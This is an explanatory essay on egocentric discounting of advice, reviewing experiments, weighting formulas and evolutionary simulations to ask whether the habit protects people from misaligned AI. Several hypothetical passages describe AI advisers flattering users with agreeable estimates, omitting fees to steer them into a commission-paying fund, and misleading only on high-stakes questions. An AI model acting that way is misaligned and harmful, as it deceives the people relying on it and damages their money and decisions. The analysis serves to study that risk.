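# Is people's tendency to discount advice a sensible defense against misaligned AI?

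## What is egocentric discounting of advice, and how strong is it?

Egocentric discounting is the tendency to give advice less weight, and one's own opinion more weight, than their accuracy warrants. Psychologists have measured it since the 1990s, mostly with estimation tasks. A person guesses the year of a historical event or the number of coins in a glass, sees someone else's guess, and can then revise their own. On average, people move about a third of the way toward the other guess. If both people are equally good at the task, moving halfway would usually give a more accurate answer.

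Researchers have mostly treated the habit of discounting advice as a flaw, because it wastes accurate advice. But people now take advice from AI systems on money, health, work and much else, and some of it may be bad in ways they cannot easily see. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its users or developers did not intend, and a manipulative AI tries to steer people's beliefs or choices by misleading or covert means. Discounting might limit the harm such systems can do, or it might just throw away good advice from the systems that work. The effect depends on whether people discount bad advice in particular or advice in general, and the usual measurements provide little evidence about that.

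### The judge-adviser experiment

Most of what psychologists know about how strongly people discount advice comes from a single experimental design, which Sniezek and Buckley set out in 1995. In it, a decision-maker, whom the literature calls the "judge", receives advice from an adviser. A typical example is the first study in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), which had thirty undergraduate participants.

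Each student sat at a computer and gave initial answers to fifteen questions about the dates of events in the last 300 years, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The computer then repeated the questions, showing beside each one the student's earlier answer and an estimate from "advisor K" or "advisor D". For each question, the computer picked the advisor's estimate at random from fifty that other students had given in an earlier study. The student then typed a final answer and was free to use the advice or ignore it. Students weren't told the correct dates during the experiment. Each final answer with better than average accuracy earned one Israeli shekel, about 30 US cents, which gave students a reason to use the advice as well as they could.

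Researchers turn the three numbers into a weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives an example in which someone starts at 150, hears 163 and ends at 155. The person moved 5 of the 13 units toward the advice, so the weight on the advice is 5/13, or 0.38. A weight of 0 means the person kept the initial answer, 0.5 means they moved halfway to the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

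The measure is undefined when the advice matches the initial answer, and it is hard to interpret when people move away from the advice or overshoot it. Such moves are uncommon (over 95% of the final answers in Yaniv's study fell between the two starting numbers), but researchers usually score a move away from the advice as zero. This raises the average weight slightly, because someone who moves away from the advice counts the same as someone who ignores it.

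The experimental setting also lacks much of the context that advice has in ordinary life. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* and found that about 82% used laboratory experiments. In the typical experiment, the adviser is an anonymous peer with whom the decision-maker has no past or future relationship, the decision takes minutes, and the participant cannot choose whether to get advice. The advisers in these studies almost never had goals of their own, and most did not know they were advising.

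The initial estimate provides a baseline, but forming it also affects how people use advice. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked people to estimate the calories in various foods and let only some of them form an independent estimate before seeing other people's. Those who had to suspend their own judgment were less egocentric in using the other opinions, and more accurate. So the discounting figures below describe people who already hold an opinion. There is no good reason to expect the same resistance from someone who consults a chatbot before thinking about the question, because they have little to defend.

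### Why half way is the benchmark

Whether a weight of 0.3 is "too low" depends on what the right weight would have been. The usual answer is 0.5, a simple average, and the sample question in Yaniv's paper shows why. The decision-maker guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and the adviser says 1830. It opened in 1869, so they are wrong by 36 and 39 years. The average of their guesses, 1867.5, is wrong by only a year and a half. If the decision-maker gave the advice a weight of 0.27, the average in that study, the revised estimate would be about 1885, which is wrong by 16 years.

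That example is unusually favorable to averaging, but the mechanism is general. When two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth, their errors partly cancel. When they fall on the same side, the midpoint's error equals the average of the two errors. If the adviser had said 1895, for example, the errors would have been 36 and 26 years, and the midpoint would have been off by 31. The expected error from averaging is therefore never larger than the expected error from picking one of the two guesses by coin toss, and it is often much smaller.

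Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, work out the best weight for the general case. They assume that neither party leans systematically high or low, and that the errors of the two are independent. Write D for the variance of the decision-maker's errors (the average squared miss) and A for the variance of the adviser's. If the decision-maker gives the advice a weight w, the final answer has an error variance of

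(1 − w)² × D + w² × A

and this is smallest when

w = D / (D + A)

If the decision-maker and adviser are equally accurate, D equals A and the best weight is 0.5. The error variance is then half of either person's alone, which makes the typical miss about 29% smaller. The best weight rises to 0.75 if the adviser's error variance is a third of the decision-maker's, and falls to 0.25 if it is three times as large. It never reaches zero, because under these assumptions even a poor adviser provides some information.

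The formula can also be used to work out how accurate an adviser would have to be, relative to oneself, to justify a given weight. A weight of 0.3 is right for an adviser whose error variance is 2.3 times one's own, which makes their typical error about one and a half times as large. People who give a weight of 0.3 to a peer of equal ability are acting as if the peer were that much less accurate than themselves.

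Discounting advice reduces accuracy less than it might seem to, at least when the adviser and the person advised are equally accurate. With w = 0.3 and D and A both at 1, the formula gives a variance of 0.58, compared with 0.50 for perfect averaging and 1 for ignoring the advice. The discounter therefore still gets 84% of the possible reduction in variance. If the adviser's error variance is a third of the discounter's, that share falls to 64%, so discounting loses more of the possible benefit as advisers improve.

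If two equally accurate people share some of their errors, for example because they read the same misleading article, moving half way towards the other's estimate is still best but improves accuracy less. An adviser who skews every answer in one direction violates the assumption of no bias, so the benchmark no longer shows how far to move.

### How far people actually move

Harvey and Fischer published one of the early measurements in 1997. Their participants learned to predict an outcome from a set of cues and then received an adviser's recommendation. According to Yaniv, they shifted about 20 to 30% of the way toward it. Yaniv and Kleinberger named the phenomenon in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), which measured the weight of advice in three studies and people's willingness to pay for advice in another. Participants discounted advice relative to their own opinion. They gave good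 advisers more weight than poor ones but tended to discount both. They also formed a view of each adviser's reliability quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

In the study of historical dates, the students gave advice a mean weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below one half. Inferior advice cannot explain this, because the advisers were slightly more accurate than the students, missing by about 50 years on average against 56 for the students' initial answers. Yaniv used the true dates to calculate the best weight for each question, and these weights averaged 0.44. Even the small weight the students gave advice cut their average miss from 56 years to 45. Raising every weight by 0.17, the gap between the two averages, would have cut the remaining error by only 3 to 6%, which was not statistically significant. As the arithmetic above also showed,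 considering an equally accurate person's opinion at all matters much more than weighting it exactly right.

The best source for the size of the effect across the field is *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. The mean weight of advice was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), which is higher than the 0.2 to 0.3 that papers in the field tend to quote, but still below one half.

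The experimenters' description of the adviser made the clearest difference. People moved 32% of the way toward advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality (novices, for example), 37% toward those with a neutral description, and 48% toward those who sounded good, such as experts or the average of many earlier participants. Even 48% is too little if the adviser really is better than the decision-maker, because a better adviser deserves more than half the weight. The 32% would be correct for an adviser with roughly twice the decision-maker's error variance, and too much for anyone worse than that.

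When people had only a neutral description to go on, they also moved further toward the advice on subjective or uncertain questions, such as sales forecasts or ratings of doctors (55% of the way), than on questions with a definite answer (35%). Much of the advice people want from an AI is on subjective or uncertain questions. Age, gender and how individualist the participants' country was made no detectable difference, although very few of the datasets included children or people over 65.

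Real discounting may be stronger than 0.39 implies, because the lopsided funnel of results suggests that studies with low weights of advice are missing, and because scoring moves away from the advice as zero raises the average. Bailey and colleagues are inconsistent about novices. In their discussion they treat the 32% and the 37% as no different, but their statistical model, which includes other factors, shows a small, statistically significant difference (p = 0.037). Their data also hardly support their claim that only an adviser's *perceived* accuracy, and not the actual accuracy, uniquely predicted how much advice people took, which would be alarming for the present question. They could code actual accuracy for only 35% of the effect sizes and left it out of the model that compared the predictors. Taken by itself, actual accuracy did predict the weight of advice.

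Their literature search ended in early 2021, before people could consult chatbots, and nearly all the advisers in the pooled data are human. Separate experiments test whether people give more or less weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from humans.

Having more advisers does not stop people from discounting advice either. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite earlier work in which people gave others' opinions about the same total weight whether they had two, four or eight advisers. The best total weight for eight independent advisers, each as accurate as the person they advise, would be eight ninths.

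### The average of a third and what goes into it

Even when the mean weight is 0.3, hardly anyone consistently moves 30% of the way toward the advice, as Soll and Larrick pointed out in 2009. On many questions people ignore the advice (a weight of 0), on some they adopt it completely (a weight of 1), and on the rest they land in between, often near the middle. Bednarik and Schultze summarise the four experiments behind this finding: people chose one of the two answers outright in close to half of the cases, averaged them in about a fifth, and gave them unequal weights in the remaining third or so.

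A person's mean weight can be 0.3 even if they never move 30% of the way towards the advice. Suppose that on ten questions a person ignores the advice five times, moves halfway to it four times and adopts it once. The weights add up to 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, so the mean is 0.3. The 450 individual answers in the dates study followed a roughly similar pattern: 58% had a weight of about 0.3 or less, 20% fell near one half, and 22% had a weight of about 0.7 or more.

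Himmelstein and Budescu found the three peaks again when they reanalysed three datasets, on forecasting, distances between European capitals and advice from algorithms. They model the decision in two stages. People first decide quickly whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only those who compromise then do the harder work of choosing a number. In their view, the zeros from people who decline lower the mean a great deal, so much of what looks like slight adjustment is outright refusal.

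This changes how discounting would protect people from a bad adviser. A misleading adviser has no effect on perhaps half of the occasions and the full intended effect on some others. If everybody always moved 30% of the way toward advice, the adviser would get 30% of the intended effect every time. In the dates study, more than a fifth of the answers went most or all of the way to a stranger's guess. The difference may not matter much for a belief that somebody can correct next week, but it does for a payment or a dose of medicine, because a person who adopts bad advice outright isn't protected by other people ignoring it.

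### Why people discount

Discounting could plausibly serve as a defense if it came from suspicion of advisers, but any protection it gave would be accidental if it came from a quirk in how people handle numbers. Psychologists have proposed several causes, which can operate together, and none explains the whole effect.

Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own answer but not the adviser's, so their own answer feels stronger. For example, someone asked about a canal may remember that it had something to do with Napoleon III, but have no idea why an adviser answered as they did. In support of this, students who knew more history gave advice a weight of 0.20, while those who knew less gave it 0.33, as one would expect if knowledge gives people reasons for their own answers.

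Later experiments cast doubt on this account. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) asked 99 people online to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them their earlier answers next to another participant's and let them revise. On one question the researchers swapped the labels, so someone who had answered 72 would read that they had answered 67 and that somebody else had said 72. About three quarters of the participants did not notice. If people favour their own answers because they remember good reasons for them, they should have leaned toward the 72, which was theirs. Instead, they leaned toward the number labelled as theirs, in this experiment and in three others. Time pressure did not reduce the effect, which it should have done if participants were quickly making up reasons for the substituted answer.

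Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which people start from their first answer and stop adjusting too soon. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, a 2022 paper on doctors and algorithms, lists anchoring among the possible mechanisms, alongside unequal access to reasons. The objections are fairly strong. Anchors normally wear off fast, but Trouche and colleagues note that people still discount advice after doing several other tasks in between. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, Wang and Du (2018) add that discounting persists even when people receive the advice before seeing the task, and so have no first answer to anchor on. Anchoring also fits the three peaks badly, since people who adjust too little should not end up at exactly zero or one so often.

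Wang and Du argue that people discount advice both because they are confident in their own answers and because they lack trust in the adviser. In the first of their three studies, fifty people estimated the number of coins in photographs of a glass and gave advice a weight of 0.24. Confidence and trust, measured by questionnaire, together explained about half of the variation between people. The experimenters then manipulated each factor. Blurring the photographs lowered people's confidence, and they gave advice a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.36 when the photographs were clear. Describing the adviser as trained raised trust, and people gave the advice a weight of 0.51, compared with 0.20 when the adviser was described as an untrained novice of average accuracy.

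The manipulations are better evidence than the questionnaires. People filled in the trust questionnaire after giving their final answers, so someone who had just accepted the advice may have rated it highly for that reason. Mean confidence was 3.43 on a scale from 0 to 6, not far above the middle, though the paper describes it as "very confident".

People's tendency to overrate themselves relative to their advisers also explains only part of the discounting. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, asked people to rate their own ability and their adviser's. People overrated themselves, but discounting remained after the researchers allowed for this. Zonca and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, gave participants feedback after every trial and, in one experiment, told them outright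 how they and their adviser compared. Participants adjusted to what they learned about the adviser but still discounted advice from every type of adviser, leaving on average 13% of the possible accuracy gains unused.

People also misunderstand averaging. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) showed that many believe the average of two estimates is no more accurate than the typical estimate in the pair. Someone who believes this will see little point in compromise. But this misunderstanding cannot be the main cause of discounting, because participants in Soll and Mannes's study readily averaged two estimates when both came from other people. They ignored advice when one of the estimates was their own, although the feedback about past accuracy was identical in both cases. Ownership of one of the estimates therefore seems to contribute to discounting.

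The explanation closest to the idea of a defense comes from Trouche and colleagues, who suggest that people evolved to discount what others tell them because other people's interests rarely match their own exactly. On this view, people do better to favour what they already believe unless there are signs that an adviser is competent and honest. They call this "vigilant conservatism". It explains the purpose of discounting, so it could be true alongside any of the mechanisms above.

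The evidence for this theory is indirect. The experiments show that the other explanations fall short, but they can't show that people discount more when an adviser has a motive to mislead, because the "adviser" was another participant with nothing to gain. According to the theory, people also stop being wary when they see signs of competence or hear good arguments. A language model usually sounds competent and can argue at length for nearly anything, so this vigilance may not hold against AI.

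### Two ways for an AI to give bad advice

The advisers in these experiments were honest and sometimes wrong. An AI can give bad advice for other reasons.

An AI assistant can be misaligned without anyone intending it. For example, a developer who wants to build a helpful home-improvement assistant trains it on users' ratings, and it learns that people give high ratings to answers they like. A user thinks that a new bathroom will cost £8,000. Comparable jobs in the area cost about £14,000, but the assistant answers £8,500 because agreeable answers did well in training. It is pursuing approval when its developer wanted accuracy, though it need not be deliberately deceiving anyone.

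Discounting does not help this user. The final estimate is £8,000 if the user gives the advice no weight, £8,150 at a weight of 0.3, and £8,500 at full trust, all thousands of pounds too low. Even if the advice doesn't change the estimate, it may do harm by making the user more confident as they go ahead with the bathroom. Schultze and colleagues (2015) found that advice close to a person's own opinion raises confidence in the final answer even when it gets no weight.

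Now a manipulative one. The assistant in a savings app steers customers toward a fund that pays the app's owner a commission. A customer expects the fund to return 5% a year, which happens to be realistic. The assistant says 9% and leaves out the fees and the two bad years. It may be doing exactly what its operator built it to do, and the motive could equally be a goal of the system's own. Here discounting helps. With a weight of 0.3 the customer ends up expecting 6.2%, an error of 1.2 points where full trust would have produced an error of 4. (How people react as such claims get more extreme is a question of its own.)

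So giving advice little weight protects people who start out roughly right from an adviser who would pull them away from the right answer, but it can't help people who start out wrong and have an adviser who agrees with them. If the savings assistant had been honest and the customer's figure had been wrong, the same low weight would have kept most of the error in place.

### Taking less advice and telling good from bad

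A person can err by rejecting good advice or by accepting bad advice. The average weight of advice cannot separate these two mistakes, so we need to measure selectivity, which is how much more often a person follows good advice than bad. Suppose Ana and Ben each receive ten good recommendations and ten bad ones.

| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Advice followed in all | Selectivity |
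|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 20 (30%) | 0 points |
| Ben | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 20 (30%) | 60 points |

Ana and Ben would appear equally wary in a study that recorded only how much advice they took, but Ana makes more mistakes. She rejects seven good recommendations and accepts three bad ones, so she makes ten mistakes. Ben rejects four good ones and accepts no bad ones, so he makes four.

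Suppose also that Ana used to be more trusting and followed six of each. She rejected four good recommendations and accepted six bad ones, so she made ten mistakes then too. Now that she is warier, she accepts three fewer bad recommendations, half as many as before, but also three fewer good ones. That trade is sensible if bad advice is common or does much more harm than good advice does good, and poor otherwise. Ben does not face the trade in the same form, because he can tell good advice from bad.

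With numerical advice, the same idea means comparing the mean weight that people give to good advice with the mean weight they give to bad advice. Few of the classic experiments report this comparison, but one of Yaniv's later studies comes close. He gave 76 people advice that a computer had generated by adding a fixed number of years to their initial answers or subtracting it from them. Half of the advice therefore pointed toward the true date and half away from it, and the participants were not told which was which.

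Participants gave slightly more weight to helpful advice than to unhelpful advice, about 0.34 against 0.28 averaged over the reported conditions. The difference was small but statistically reliable. People with more historical knowledge distinguished the two somewhat better (0.31 against 0.23) than people with less (0.37 against 0.32). Participants discounted nearly all advice by roughly two thirds, and their final estimates were barely more accurate than their initial ones. Their average error fell from 65.6 years to 63.4, a change that could easily be due to chance.

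People were far more responsive to descriptions of the adviser. In the pooled data of Bailey and colleagues, advisers described as high-quality got 16 points more weight than those described as low-quality, and in Wang and Du's study the gap between trained and untrained advisers was 31 points. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison with Yaniv's six points. Relying on descriptions works only when they are true. They were true in Wang and Du's study because the experimenters gave the "expert" label to the better estimates, but a manipulative AI can describe itself falsely.

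## When would discounting advice be the right policy?

Giving all advice a low weight can be right if a small part of it is very bad and people cannot tell which part. Under the averaging benchmark, a weight of 0.3 is too low for advice from an equally accurate person, but that benchmark assumes advisers are honest and unbiased.

### A formula with bad advice in it

Write D, as before, for the variance of the decision-maker's errors and A for the variance of an honest adviser's. Now suppose that a share q of the advice is off by a further large amount, B, and that it errs upward as often as downward, whatever mistake the decision-maker happens to be making. This adds q × B² to the adviser's error variance, and the best weight becomes

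w* = D / (D + A + q × B²)

Because B is squared, bad advice can be rare and still matter a good deal. Suppose we measure errors in units of the decision-maker's typical error (one standard deviation), so that D = 1, and that an honest adviser is equally accurate, so that A = 1 too. A weight of 0.3 is then best when q × B² is about 1.33. This happens when about one piece of advice in 7 is off by 3 standard deviations, one in 19 is off by 5, or one in 75 is off by 10. For example, someone whose guesses at the price of a used car typically miss by £1,000 should move 30% of the way toward advice if roughly one adviser in 19 is off by £5,000.

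Discounting advice adds a little error when the advice is honest and removes much more when the advice is badly wrong. With honest advice, giving it a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5 raises the average squared error from 0.50 to 0.58. When the advice is off by 5 standard deviations, the lower weight cuts the squared error from 6.75 to 2.83. The lower weight therefore reduces average error overall if more than one piece of advice in 50 is that bad. This is a fairly strong point in favor of discounting, since one seriously misleading piece of advice in 50 doesn't seem an absurd guess about ordinary life.

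The best weight on advice is much higher if the adviser is much more accurate than the person it advises. Suppose an honest adviser's typical error is 0.3 of the decision-maker's, so that A = 0.09. The best weight is then 1/1.09, or about 0.92, which gives an average squared error of 0.083. A weight of 0.3 gives 0.498, six times as much.

| Share of advice that is bad | How far off it is (standard deviations) | Best weight, equally accurate adviser | Best weight, adviser with 0.3 of the error |
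|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 1 in 19 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 1 in 10 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

If one piece of advice in 19 is off by 5 standard deviations, the best weight for the accurate adviser falls from 0.92 to 0.42. But a weight as low as 0.3 is sensible only if about one piece in 11 is that bad. Even adopting every answer outright is better than using a weight of 0.3, unless more than about one answer in 56 is that bad.

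These figures depend on squared error being the right measure of harm. The best weight is higher if harm grows only in proportion to the error, because rare extremes then matter less. It is lower if a large error is ruinous, as with some doses of medicine. The formula also treats B as fixed, although an adviser who expects a discount could exaggerate to compensate.

### Populations that evolve to discount

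Nobody knows the q and B of the advice they get. People might still have acquired a suitable habit through evolution or culture if those who trusted too much fared worse. Jaquiery's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Exploring Social Metacognition* (2021), tests whether this could happen by simulating populations whose members inherit a way of using advice.

In the simulations, which make up the chapter *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, 1,000 agents each make 60 decisions. For each one, an agent starts with an estimate that has some random error, gets advice from one of its ten contacts, and combines the two using a fixed self-weight (one minus the weight of advice). The agents then reproduce and die, and the more accurate ones are more likely to have offspring. The offspring inherit their parent's self-weight, with a 1% chance of a small mutation, but not its skill. Jaquiery ran the simulation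 for 100 generations, 50 times at each of seven settings, in three scenarios.

In the scenario closest to this question, advisers sometimes give an extreme answer on the wrong side of the truth. Self-weights quickly rose above 50% and stayed there, rising further where bad advice was more common. Very bad advice on just 0.6 to 0.9% of occasions was enough to produce average self-weights of 70 to 80%, about the same as those of human participants.

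Nobody lies in the other two scenarios. In one, advice is noisier than the agent's own estimate, as it might be if people took less care over other people's problems than over their own. Around 30% extra noise again produced self-weights of 70 to 80%. Discounting also evolved in the other scenario, where advisers are as able and honest as the agents they advise, but about half of them exaggerate their confidence. The task is to judge whether a value is above or below 50, and an answer further from 50 expresses more confidence. Each agent interprets advice as if everyone used its own scale, so agents who don't exaggerate take exaggerated advice too seriously, and agents who do exaggerate don't take plain advice seriously enough.

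The direction of these results is believable, but their size is hard to reconcile with the formula. Jaquiery describes the bad advice as shifted by three standard deviations of the adviser's own error. If 0.9% of advice is like that, the best weight on advice should fall only from 0.50 to about 0.47. Self-weights of 70 to 80% at such low rates would require advice that is roughly 15 to 18 standard deviations off. The scoring can't explain the gap, because the agents' fitness depended on plain distance from the truth, which penalizes rare extremes less than squared error does. The noisy scenario has a similar but smaller mismatch. Adding 30% more noise justifies a self-weight of about 63%, while 70% would require about 50% more noise. The simulations are therefore better evidence that discounting can evolve than of how little bad advice is needed for it to do so.

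They do show how a population can evolve caution that doesn't benefit most of its members. If 0.6 to 0.9% of advice is bad, about 58 to 70% of agents would get through all 60 decisions without receiving any, and extra caution only hurt them. Cautious agents did better on average only because a few of them avoided a very large error. Jaquiery adds that if only the best agent in each generation had reproduced, the winner would probably always have been a fully trusting agent that happened never to get bad advice.

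Jaquiery concludes that people may deeply expect advice to be worth less than their own opinion, and that a few honest trials in a laboratory do little to change this expectation. If so, people should discount advice less when a decision rests on objective criteria than when it rests on subjective ones. In the data pooled by Bailey and colleagues, however, people who knew little about the adviser moved further toward the advice on subjective or uncertain questions. The tasks compared differed in many ways, so this is only modest evidence against the theory.

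### Is wariness an adaptation or a mistake?

The simulations illustrate an older argument about communication, made in *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010). Other people are mistaken no more often than we are and know things we don't, so if only competence mattered, we would benefit from relying on them, even blindly. But their interests rarely match ours exactly, and a speaker who wants to produce some effect in a listener does best by choosing whatever message will produce it, true or false. Yet people communicate all the time, which they would have no reason to do if it usually harmed the listener. Sperber and colleagues infer that people must have ways of checking what others tell them, which they call epistemic vigilance.

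Some psychologists think that people instead believe first and check later. In an experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, participants read invented facts about the meaning of Hopi words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Distracting them during the signal made them more likely to remember false statements as true, as if they had believed each statement when they read it. Sperber and colleagues answer that nobody has a reason to check whether "a Monishna is a star". When Hasson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2005 with statements that would be informative even if false, such as whether Patrick is a good father, the effect disappeared.

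Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, but it is compatible with trusting people a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a busy street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but still pay some attention to where the strangers are going, and more when somebody starts to stagger. A person who moves 30% of the way toward all advice is not vigilant in this sense, just as a pedestrian who kept the same distance from everybody would not be.

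The psychologist Hugo Mercier worked on both that paper and the study of swapped labels by Trouche and colleagues. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), he argues that people reject messages that clash with their existing beliefs as part of a system that generally works well. Trouche and colleagues apply the same idea to advice experiments and call it "vigilant conservatism", though they say that specific tests of it are still missing.

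There is decent evidence that people respond to an adviser's motives when they can see them. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) models a listener who judges a recommendation by how much the adviser stands to gain and how much the adviser cares about the listener. If a stranger earns $1,000 for every credit card referral, the bonus is enough to explain the recommendation, so the listener learns little about the card. The bonus matters less if the recommendation comes from the listener's partner. In the first of two experiments, 626 American adults judged recommendations about a credit card, a house or a prescription, from advisers who varied in closeness and in how much they gained. Average judgments across the sixteen combinations correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. The second experiment, with 555 people, found that incentives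 increased trust when adviser and listener shared the payoff, so people weren't just distrusting anyone who stood to gain.

The fit is impressive, but the study's design made a good fit easier to get. Participants saw all sixteen combinations, which made the contrasts hard to miss, and the researchers fitted three parameters of the model to the responses. More importantly here, the vignettes stated the adviser's incentive outright, whereas a manipulative AI would have every reason to hide its own.

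Watson and Morgan (2024), in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, let people give real advice in an online game for two players. Player 2 saw either player 1's advice or, by "spying", player 1's actual answer. When the players competed, advice was least honest and information from the other player had the least influence. Given the choice, player 2 preferred to spy. Under every payoff, however, advice had more influence than spying when player 2 could choose what to see, and less when player 2 could not.

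A competing view is that discounting mostly wastes good information. *Social information use and social information waste* (Morin, Jacquet and colleagues, 2021) reviewed five types of experiment in which people could learn from others' estimates, choices or designs. It found 45 studies in which people clearly gave too little weight to what they learned from others, and four in which they gave too much. In some tasks, participants lost a considerable part of their possible earnings by relying on their own information, and almost nothing by following other people.

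Defenders of discounting can reply that laboratory advice is unusually safe, so a habit suited to real life will look wasteful there. Morin and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because revising an estimate of a price or a date after hearing someone else's is fairly ordinary in real life. They also raise a more direct problem for the vigilance account. In most of these experiments, participants see an answer from someone who showed no sign of wanting to influence anybody, so people guarding against manipulation should be less wary. And in one kind of game, people seem to trust other players' choices more when those players know their choices will be seen, though Morin and colleagues call this evidence merely suggestive.

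*Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information* (Cruz y Celis Peniche, 2026) tested whether people avoid copying because information from others feels riskier. In an online farming game, 240 British adults learned which crops paid best, some by copying and some by exploring on their own, and then chose between a risky lottery and a sure gain. The lotteries carried the same risk for everyone, so any difference in willingness to gamble should have come from how people had learned. As the title indicates, the study counts against perceived risk as the reason people avoid copying.

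Two findings in Jaquiery's review of the literature also fit poorly with the idea that discounting is an inborn defense. People give some weight to numbers they know are randomly generated, about as much as they give to advice from people who aren't labeled as experts. Children between three and six can tell knowledgeable advisers from ignorant ones but give exceptionally high weight to advice from both. The finding about children is easier to explain, because young children mostly learn from their parents, who have little to gain by misleading them.

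In the first experiment by Trouche and colleagues, the "other participant's" answers to the ordinary questions were correct. People gave them an average weight of 0.23, when the best weight for advice that is always right is 1. They had no way of knowing how good the advice was, so the low weight is compatible with vigilant conservatism. But people who are wary in this way will treat an excellent adviser like a mediocre one until they have evidence of the difference.

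There is good evidence that people respond to advisers' visible motives, but only weak evidence that the general discount exists because of deception. Even if the habit evolved as a defense against human liars, it would protect people from AI only to the extent that AI advice goes wrong at similar rates and in similar ways.

### How far the argument carries over to AI

The agents in Jaquiery's simulations could not learn about their advisers, tell them apart or judge whether their advice was plausible, so the policy that evolved was the best one for someone who cannot be selective at all. With the earlier adviser, who is as accurate as the decision-maker except when misleading them by 5 standard deviations about one time in 19, averaging all advice gives a mean squared error of 0.83. The best uniform discount reduces that to 0.70. Someone who recognized and ignored every piece of bad advice,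 and averaged the rest, would reduce it to 0.53.

Imperfect detection helps too. A person who caught half of the bad advice, and never rejected good advice by mistake, could reach 0.64. The best weight for the remaining advice would then rise from 0.30 to 0.37. In this calculation, checking advice lets a person trust the rest more, much as it does on Sperber's busy street. A person who can't tell good advice from bad has to give all of it the lower weight.

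An AI can mislead without saying anything false, which leaves less for people to detect. A researcher funded by a drug company does this by truthfully reporting that some patients improved and omitting that most did not. Franke uses this example to introduce a computational model of selective truth-telling. In the model, listeners who assume that a speaker wants to inform them learn quickly from cooperative speakers but are easy to persuade, while listeners who allow for an agenda infer the truth more accurately. But to allow for an agenda, listeners need some idea of what it might be.

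AI may also be much more accurate than the people who consult it, at least on some subjects, and people's usual discounting of advice is least suitable in that case. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* found that participants gave advice an average weight below 0.5 even when the adviser was more accurate than they were. If an AI's typical error is 0.3 times its user's, as in the table, a weight of 0.3 achieves only about 55% of the possible reduction in squared error, and a weight of 0.5 achieves about 80%. Jaquiery's argument for discounting applies to an adviser who is about as good as oneself and occasionally dishonest, so it doesn't justify applying the same discount to a much better one.

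*Dimensions of Disagreement* (2023) suggests that when people learn that an adviser represents a problem very differently from them, an error may lead them to discount its advice out of caution. (The paper calls this difference "misalignment", but uses the term for how two minds represent a subject, not for their goals.) This caution seems reasonable up to a point. When a human accountant gets a tax rule wrong, a client can guess roughly which other rules to double-check. When an adviser works in an unfamiliar way, the client has less idea where the next error will be, so q and B are harder to estimate. That is a reason for more caution about an AI with an uneven record, but it doesn't determine how much weight its advice should get.

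Another difference is that many people consult the same model. In Jaquiery's simulations, a bad adviser reached only a handful of contacts, and misleading answers could be too high or too low depending on the agent. A biased AI can push all its users in the same direction.

Suppose an accurate AI, again with A = 0.09, is biased upward by half a standard deviation on some question. Each user should still give its advice a lot of weight, because the bias adds only 0.25 to its error variance. The best weight is about 0.75, which cuts the user's expected squared error by three quarters. But if a million people use that weight, their average estimate moves up by 0.37 standard deviations, whereas without the AI their separate errors would have largely cancelled. With a weight of 0.3, the average would move by 0.15. People in real crowds already share errors, so the loss would be smaller. Still,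 where the outcome depends on an average, as market prices and election results partly do, the best weight for each person can be too high for the group.

Morin and colleagues discuss a related explanation of discounting, that copying others becomes less useful as more people copy, because fewer of them contribute information of their own. They object that people in experiments copy too little for this to be a concern. The objection may not hold where millions of people get their answers from a few models. A user who keeps some independence there loses a little accuracy but helps everyone else a little.

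### An AI that misleads only when it matters

The analysis so far has counted every question equally. But a manipulative AI has good reason to be honest about recipes, spelling and bus times and mislead people only about, say, where to move a pension. It would then be right nearly all the time and could still do a lot of harm.

If some questions matter more than others, q in the formula should be the misleading answers' share of the total importance, instead of their share of the number of questions. Suppose someone asks the accurate AI 1,000 questions. Ten of them each matter a hundred times as much as any of the rest, and on one of those ten the AI misleads by 5 standard deviations. That answer is only 0.1% of the answers, which suggests a weight of 0.90, but it has about 5% of the total importance, which lowers the best single weight to 0.43. The table gives the expected total of squared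 errors, with each squared error on an important question multiplied by 100.

| How the person uses the AI | Expected total error |
|---|---|
| Weight of 0.92 on every question | 2,270 |
| Ignores the AI | 1,990 |
| Weight of 0.30 on every question | 1,220 |
| Weight of 0.43 on every question | 1,140 |
| Weight of 0.92 on ordinary questions and 0.28 on important ones | 800 |

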